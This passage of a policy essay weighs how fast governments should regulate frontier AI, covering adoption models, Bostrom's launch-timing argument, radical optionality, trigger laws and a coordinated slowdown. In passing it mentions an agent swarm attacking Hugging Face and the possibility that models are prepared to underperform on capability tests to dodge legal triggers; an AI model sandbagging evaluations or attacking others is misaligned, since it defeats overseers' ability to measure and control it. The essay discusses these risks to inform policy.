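
The 40 and 60 years describe how long society should take to adopt AI, not how long society has to decide how to govern it. In the model, the technology keeps improving at the same rate even if nobody uses it, and it does harm only in industries that have adopted it. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit that last assumption, because it happened during a test.

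### Learning through use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, instead assumes that people discover AI's harms by using it, and that wider use is more likely to reveal them. Under that assumption, delaying adoption also delays the discovery of harms.

Suppose that widespread use of AI brings a benefit of 1 a year, but also does harm of 4 a year if AI is dangerous. A government that couldn't learn whether AI is dangerous should allow it only if the chance of danger is below 25%. If a year of use would reveal the answer, and the government could then stop it, it should allow AI at any chance of danger up to 40%. At 40%, the expected net loss in the first year is 0.6, which equals the expected benefit in the second year, when the government continues only if AI is safe.

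If AI use can't be reversed, the effect of being able to learn depends on what the government would have done otherwise. At a 20% chance of danger, a government that couldn't learn would allow AI everywhere, but one that can learn should start at about two thirds of full scale and expand if no harm appears. At a 28% chance, the government should allow a little over 40% of full scale to learn whether AI is dangerous, though it would have allowed none without that chance to learn.

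| How people learn | Effect on early use if it is reversible | Effect on early use if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | More | Less for an optimist; sometimes more for a pessimist |
| With time alone | None | Less for an optimist; none for a pessimist |

An optimist here is someone who would allow AI without learning more. The bottom row describes what Gans calls "lab learning", his interpretation of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. Their disagreement predates the debate over AI. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land.

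People learn about AI both by testing it before release and by seeing what happens when people use it. Before releasing Mythos Preview to the public, Anthropic discovered how well it could find software vulnerabilities. But a laboratory test can't show how years of chatbot use will affect teenagers, or whether employers will stop hiring junior staff. Gans gives the example of schools, where AI makes students' work harder to assess and might discourage students at first, but might also give them personal tuition that helps in the long run. A short trial could miss that later benefit.

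Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, but learning through use is much less attractive when the harm could be catastrophic. If the harm in the example were 100 a year instead of 4, the government should allow AI only if the chance of danger were below about 2%, even if it could stop the use of AI after a year. If the first clear evidence of danger were a global catastrophe, society might have no chance to act on it.

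A limited trial is often a reasonable compromise. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans favours small experiments over a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. A trial suits an AI tutor, which a few schools can try and then abandon, but not published weights, because nobody can recall them.

### When waiting teaches little

In the two-period model, waiting always reveals the truth. Suppose instead that the government learns nothing by waiting, and that the chance of danger stays at 10%. The expected loss is then 10, while the rule costs 5, so the government would pass the rule later anyway if it still could. Waiting saves only the early cost of 1. The threshold for *h*, the chance that the window will close, falls from 0.34 to 0.20, so a smaller chance is enough to justify acting now.

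Expecting to learn little from waiting doesn't always justify adopting the rule. If the chance of danger is 1%, the expected loss is 1, so the rule isn't worth its cost of 5 at either date. A government that expects to learn nothing should immediately choose whatever looks best on present evidence.

Learning about the most serious risks may be slow. Leicht notes that economic data, such as figures on jobs and growth, lag behind AI's effects. He imagines systems that stay just below a dangerous level of ability for many months, until a small improvement takes them over it. During those months, the data would look reassuring. Acemoglu and Lensman's principle that no news is good news would then be misleading, because a year without a disaster caused by weaker systems is weak evidence about the next system.

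How long learning takes also affects the cost of acting early. Suppose learning takes ten years instead of two, and the rule costs 0.5 in each of those years. With the original 10% chance of danger and 50% chance of repeal, the government should act now if the yearly chance of the window closing is above about 13%, compared with 19% before. Slower learning gives the window more years to close, but it also means society may live longer under an unnecessary rule.

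### Lives lost to delay

Even a rule that works can do great harm if it delays large benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives this harm great weight in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, each year of delay might mean many deaths that it could have prevented. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

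His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person now alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old today, average remaining life would be about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy if the chance of killing everyone, *x*, satisfied:

**(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%**

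Waiting might still be better than launching at a risk of 96%, because the system might become safer in the meantime. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The best time to launch is when another year of research would save no more expected years of life than people would lose by waiting. The table uses his formula and gives years of life in the distant future the same weight as earlier ones.

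| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A long delay is justified only if the risk starts high and research progresses at a moderate pace. Waiting hardly helps if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

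Bostrom expects researchers to make AGI systems safer most quickly once they can study the systems themselves. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the pause comes that late, there will be little time to arrange it. A leading company could use its lead over competitors to pause alone, but Bostrom thinks that lead is currently only a few months. For a longer pause, governments would need to have already built MIRI's "off switch".

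He also lists ways in which a pause could do harm:

- If it comes too early, people may think it was pointless and refuse another when they need it.
- Development may move to military programmes or to less cooperative countries.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.
- A temporary pause may become permanent.

Some of these are problems with repeal, while others would make the rule less likely to prevent the loss. In the two-period model, both kinds raise the threshold for acting early.

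The results depend heavily on what people value. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this focus very unlike Bostrom's earlier work, which emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. If those people count, extinction is a far greater loss, and a long delay can be worthwhile even if it makes extinction only slightly less likely. Bostrom reached that conclusion in 2003. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that important factors are missing.

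The benefits are also uncertain. If superintelligence extended average remaining life to 60 years instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 33%. Even with 1,400 years, it would fall to 44% for people who give each later year of life 3% less weight than the one before. A much better quality of life after the launch would raise it again. Other medical advances, such as an ordinary drug that slowed ageing, could also make waiting less harmful by letting more people live to see a later, safer launch.

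In the two-period model, *c*1 includes the benefits that people give up before they know the truth. If delaying those benefits raises *c*1 from 1 to 5, the threshold for *h* rises from 0.34 to 0.76. If *c*1 exceeds 7.25, the government should wait even if the window is certain to close. This is a serious objection to halting AI that would save many lives, but a much weaker one to requiring developers to report accidents, which would delay few cures.

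## Policies for a short, a long or an unknown window

People who think there is little time to govern AI tend to want different laws from people who think there are decades, and some want measures that would help either way. Nobody knows how much time there is, so it matters how badly each policy would turn out if its supporters were wrong.

### Limits before proof of harm

If the window is short, governments can't wait for a catastrophe to prove that AI is dangerous. Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI argues that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, because restricting its deployment would not be enough. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict development in this way, and Barnett's chip controls would prepare for it.

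A ban on larger training runs could prevent an irreversible disaster if a dangerous model is two years away. If it is thirty years away, the same ban would deprive people of years of better medicine and higher incomes, and give officials wide powers over computing that they might be slow to give up. Bostrom warns that a ban that seemed pointless could also make people refuse a later one when they needed it.

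A short window also affects how people who worry about AI should spend their time and money. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. In a 2025 series of posts that included *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, he estimated that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He thought the field had good proposals but too few people to persuade legislators to adopt them.

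The argument for moving researchers into advocacy is stronger when time is short, since a study that takes three years to influence a minister is no use if the window closes in two. Kingdon's work supports this argument only in part, since someone must write a workable proposal before politicians start paying attention. Research on how to verify a treaty could therefore be as urgent as lobbying for one. If the window is long, moving most researchers into advocacy could leave campaigners pressing for rules that nobody has tested.

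### Whether hurried rules are bad rules

Critics of early limits reply that legislators who don't understand a technology write bad laws for it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping. Personal computers made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

They also cite SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million, excluding DeepSeek's other costs. If the bill had been enacted, California would have needed a new law to change the threshold.

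Hurried rules can also restrict too much. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

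These examples are good evidence against detailed rules that only a legislature can change. They are weaker evidence for waiting, because a government that waits for a disaster may have to write its law in a few weeks. Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government to regulate harshly and badly once it realises how much AI is about to change. The encryption rules were also mistakes that people could correct, but a government that acts too late to stop a dangerous model may be unable to correct its mistake.

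### Resilience and ordinary law

For Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect a long window, the main alternative is resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. They explain why in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which replies to Derek Thompson's call for "extraordinary" government action. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it has of three features:

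- It restricts an activity because of expected harm that nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers.

They don't rule out such measures, but they want stronger reasons for them. They regard chip export controls as modest, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, which came a few weeks after the essay, arguably had all three features.

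Their objection to keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation is that it gets harder every year. Openly published models are only months behind the best ones, so a government would have to restrict open models, paid access to closed ones and eventually research. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat it. Spending on resilience means that society does not depend on a single barrier:

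- **Cybersecurity:** Governments would pay people to find flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids, and would help the operators fix them.
- **Biology:** Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders, officials would track dangerous materials, and trusted experts would try to get round these controls to find gaps.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a precedent software that finds vulnerabilities automatically. Such tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

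Barnett would dispute their claim that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, since only a few factories make the chips for frontier training. They disagree partly because they are considering different stages. Chip controls can help prevent the training of a model but do little once somebody has published it.

If the window proves short, money spent on resilience will still reduce misuse, but better hospital software won't stop an AI system that its own developer can't control. Resilience also takes a long time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a while in the early days of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also admit that the US government is bad at the necessary work. That work involves many agencies, new funding and years of coordination, which makes it harder than issuing an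 order to a few AI companies.

Resilience is more urgent than one might expect of a policy associated with a long window, because hospitals and similar organisations are slow to install defences. If a developer holds back a model for six months, a software company may have time to fix its products, but a hospital will be safe only if it started installing defences long before that.

Ordinary law covers many other harms. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that US regulators were applying existing rules to software used in hiring, lending, housing and public benefits years before ChatGPT. People who see AI as a normal technology would strengthen those rules, but regulators designed their methods for software that makes predictions. A regulator can test whether a lender's scoring system treats two groups differently, but it is harder to test a chatbot that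 a bank's staff use for hundreds of tasks.

These rules are worth having even if the window for restraining frontier AI is short, because unfair hiring software does harm in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor's other priority, reducing uncertainty, would also help in that case, although governments would still have to act on what they learned.

### The ban on state AI laws

A proposed ban on state AI laws would have prevented states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. The final version would have lasted five years, exempted some general laws and applied only to states that accepted certain federal money for broadband. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill in 2025.

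Supporters of the ten-year pause on state AI laws were reasonably concerned that companies selling the same frontier model in every state could find fifty sets of rules expensive to follow. Winter and Bullock agree that a single federal system would be better, but Congress had no such system to replace the state laws. The sponsors were therefore assuming either that nothing the states could do in those ten years would matter much, or that Congress would act before state action would have mattered.

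Both assumptions were doubtful. Ten years before the vote, the transformer did not exist, so the technology can change completely within a decade. Congress also passes few laws. Winter and Bullock count only 27 in 2023, and infer that Congress would have been unlikely to repeal the ban or follow it with a substantial AI law. They found no earlier case of Congress blocking nearly all state regulation of a new technology before deciding on its own approach.

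The ban on state AI laws would have been a mistake even if the window were long. State laws are experiments, and legislators elsewhere can learn from the ones that fail. If the window is short, the ban would have stopped the only American legislatures that were passing frontier AI laws. Congress could have dealt with conflicting rules by overriding particular state laws once it had passed its own.

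By late 2026, the debate had shifted to which state rules a federal law should replace. In November, Anthropic's chief executive argued that in most areas the law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on frontier safety but would let Congress override more state rules on matters such as deepfakes and labelling AI-generated content.

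### Preparing without knowing the date

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), propose a strategy for governments that don't know how long they have. Under "radical optionality", governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well later. The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, with effects at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, could really arrive within ten years.
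2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its risks and benefits will be, or how best to manage them.
3. Governments will have to oversee it to some degree, because it will have important military as well as civilian uses.
4. Building the capacity to oversee it takes years, so governments can't wait until it exists.

Their measures mostly cost public money instead of restricting developers:

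- **Reporting and transparency:** Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive details to a federal agency. An abandoned US rule would have required roughly five companies to send an email every few months. Outside auditors would later check the companies' claims.
- **Whistleblower protection:** Employees could report a serious danger even if their employer had broken no law. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose jobs involve managing catastrophic risk.
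- **Flexible definitions:** An agency would define and update terms such as "frontier model", which would avoid the problem with SB 1047's threshold.
- **Testing:** Governments would test models themselves and pay for independent testers.
- **Security:** Officials would set standards to protect model weights from thieves and foreign spies, and could make them a condition of government contracts.
- **Hiring:** Agencies would recruit more experts than they currently need and keep a reserve to call on in an emergency. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as the US gives its equivalent.

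Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on such measures, because even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify doing so. Their argument is stronger for money than for political capital. If Congress passes only 27 laws in a year, working on a testing agency leaves it less time for a treaty or a limit on training.

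Winter and Bullock answer several objections to their proposals. Regulators with new powers might use them too early, but most of the proposed measures provide information and staff rather than power over companies. Flexible rules give the public less say, so they want elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They don't propose wider emergency powers because a government might use its control over AI to entrench itself. They cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

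The last objection is that private standards could be enough. Winter and Bullock value such standards but point out that a group of companies can't legally force another company to comply.

If transformative AI never arrives, radical optionality would mean that taxpayers had paid for some unnecessary experts and companies had done some unnecessary paperwork. That is a small harm compared with a mistaken ban. The greater danger with radical optionality is that a government prepares well but never acts.

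### When preparation is not enough

Preparation shortens a measure's lead time, but officials still have to decide to adopt the measure before the window closes. Suppose the window closes in 2035 and a government cuts the lead time from six years to one. The last date for a decision moves from 2029 to 2034. If officials are not convinced until 2036, the measure will still come too late.

Winter and Bullock accept that regulation may become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing. But Barnett finds no reliable indicator that comes before the point of no return, so those signs may appear too late. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that measures to keep options open were not enough.

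Better reporting would help only if companies reported the right events. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the Hugging Face attack could go unreported unless EU regulators interpret the Act according to its purpose. It cites two security incidents from May and June 2026 that came to light only after that attack.

Legislators could reduce the risk of preparing endlessly by deciding in advance what would make them act. *Adaptive AI Laws*, Martin Skladany's article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's Digest, proposes passing laws now that would take effect only when a stated event occurs. Heavy job losses could trigger higher unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich, while job growth could trigger better sick leave. Other rules would tighten gradually as models became more powerful. Some experiments, such as letting AI build its own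 biological agents in an automated laboratory, might become illegal at a certain point.

AI companies have made similar promises to add safeguards when a model reaches a given capability. Skladany considers these promises inadequate because they don't bind every company, carry no penalties and let companies decide what is safe enough. With a law, companies would also know in advance what to expect.

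A trigger has to come well before the danger. If a safeguard takes a year to put in place after the trigger, and the relevant ability doubles every four months, that ability will be eight times greater by the time the safeguard works. Legislators should therefore set the trigger at no more than an eighth of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every seven months, they can set it at about 30% of that level.

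Officials must also be able to measure the trigger. Skladany's employment laws are practical because governments already publish unemployment figures, but dangerous capabilities are much harder to measure. A law based on METR's time horizons would have been hard to apply in 2026, when the best models became too capable for the tests to measure. A company could also avoid a trigger by preparing its models to do badly on the relevant test.

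When nobody can reliably measure a danger, a legislature could pass limits that begin in two years unless it votes to cancel them. Legislators who opposed the limits would have to act by that date, so doing nothing would no longer favour delay. The limits might prove unnecessary if the danger were still far away, so the law should also say when they expire.

### Slowing the frontier

Some people inside AI companies want to lengthen the window. In July 2026, nearly 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Like MIRI, they treated building the tools as a separate step from using them.

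That distinction allowed people with different views to sign. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. Sam Altman was more willing to slow down, saying that developers might have to do so to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

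In September, Dario Amodei argued that developers should slow down now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable swarm of agents that behaved like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders can check their training and safety practices.
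2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Companies would continue to train models under this plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei added principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

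### What to do with an extra year or two

Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make AI systems safer. How much developers would have to slow down depends on how close those capabilities are. If they are one year away at the current pace, developers would have to halve the pace to gain a year, or cut it to a third to gain two. If they are four years away, slowing by 20% would gain a year. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, so halving it would only return it to about its earlier level.

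The benefit of extra time also depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20%. Two extra years would lower it to 5% if research halves it each year, but only to about 16% if research cuts it by a tenth each year. Nobody has measured this rate, so Amodei's claim is a judgement about how useful the research would be.

Amodei is more confident about slowing AI development now than he would have been in 2023, when others first called for a pause. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. He compares studying the risks of advanced AI on those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models give researchers much more to study. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the extra time to operate more carefully, research alignment and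 how models work internally, and test models for longer.

Governments could have used extra time in 2023 to hire staff and write laws, neither of which needed better models. They would have to use any time they gain now in the same way. Two years would be enough to pass a law like SB 53, which California adopted a year after the veto of SB 1047. It would not be enough for a law like the EU AI Act, which took more than three years to enter into force, or for the chip-monitoring systems that Ansari expects to take six to eight years.

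If the window is long, slowing AI development delays its benefits and adds little safety. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay of a year or two could lead to many more deaths.

### Competition, antitrust and China

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes leading developers who agree they may soon need to slow down but can't do so alone. Embedded evaluators could help by showing each company that its rivals were keeping their promises. Mowshowitz doubts the evaluators are ready for this, because companies have not given them all the access promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

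Mark Zuckerberg argues instead that companies already have a strong reason to fix unsafe models, since consumers won't buy a dangerous product. That is true of dangers to customers, but market pressure does less to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was not a customer who could have chosen a safer model.

US competition law is another obstacle, because the Sherman Act forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as such a restriction, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their case from the companies'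 public statements.

Lawyers disagree about how serious the problem is. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes a former Justice Department official who believes that agreements to prevent a catastrophe are lawful. It also describes a case that shows why regulators are wary. The European Commission fined car manufacturers about $1 billion because, after working together on technology to reduce emissions, they agreed not to do better than the law required.

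AI companies could likewise agree on a weak safety standard and present it as caution. Congress could avoid this problem by setting the limit itself, since companies would then be obeying a law rather than making a deal with one another. But passing the law would use up some of the time the slowdown was meant to gain.

China is the hardest case. Amodei wants the US to slow down while tightening controls on chips so that China can't catch up. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* questions this combination, using KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute's game-theoretic model of two rivals. In one outcome of the model, the leader pauses and the rival sprints to overtake it. Greater fear of a catastrophe stops the rival from sprinting, but having fewer chips does not. If that is right, sharing evidence about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack could do more to bring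 about an agreement than export controls.

Verification is also difficult. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them reliably. From outside, a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Governments would need inspectors inside, or the monitoring technology that Ansari thinks is years away.

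Neither government welcomed the proposal. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Later in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. A speed limit would require far more, but it would have to start with this kind of contact.

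### Measures for either window

The table compares the main measures. The last column gives a judgement about whether each is worth its likely cost with both a short and a long window, which depends a lot on how legislators write the law.

| Measure | If the window is short | If the window is long | Worth taking under both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Officials learn of dangers sooner | Officials learn which harms are real | Yes |
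| Expert staff and government testing | Governments can act faster | Ordinary regulation improves | Yes |
| Security for model weights | Thieves can't spread a dangerous model | Companies lose fewer secrets | Yes |
| Stronger cyber defences and DNA screening | Misuse does less harm, but loss of control remains possible | Society is safer from attacks with or without AI | Yes |
| Research on verifying limits on training | A treaty becomes enforceable sooner | Governments may waste a modest sum | Yes |
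| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders can check safety promises | Evidence improves, at some risk to trade secrets | Yes |
| Laws with triggers | Legislators save time if the trigger comes early enough | Companies bear little cost unless the trigger is met | Yes, if officials can measure the trigger |
| Rules for AI in hiring and lending | Applicants gain protection, but the closing date stays the same | Regulators can improve the rules case by case | Yes |
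| Coordinated slowdown of frontier AI | Researchers and governments gain time | People wait longer for AI's benefits | No, mainly for a short window |
| Ban on larger training runs now | Governments may prevent an irreversible disaster | People lose large benefits for little gain in safety | No, only for a short window |
| Ban on state AI laws with no federal replacement | The fastest American legislatures can't act | Legislators learn less about which rules work | No, under neither |
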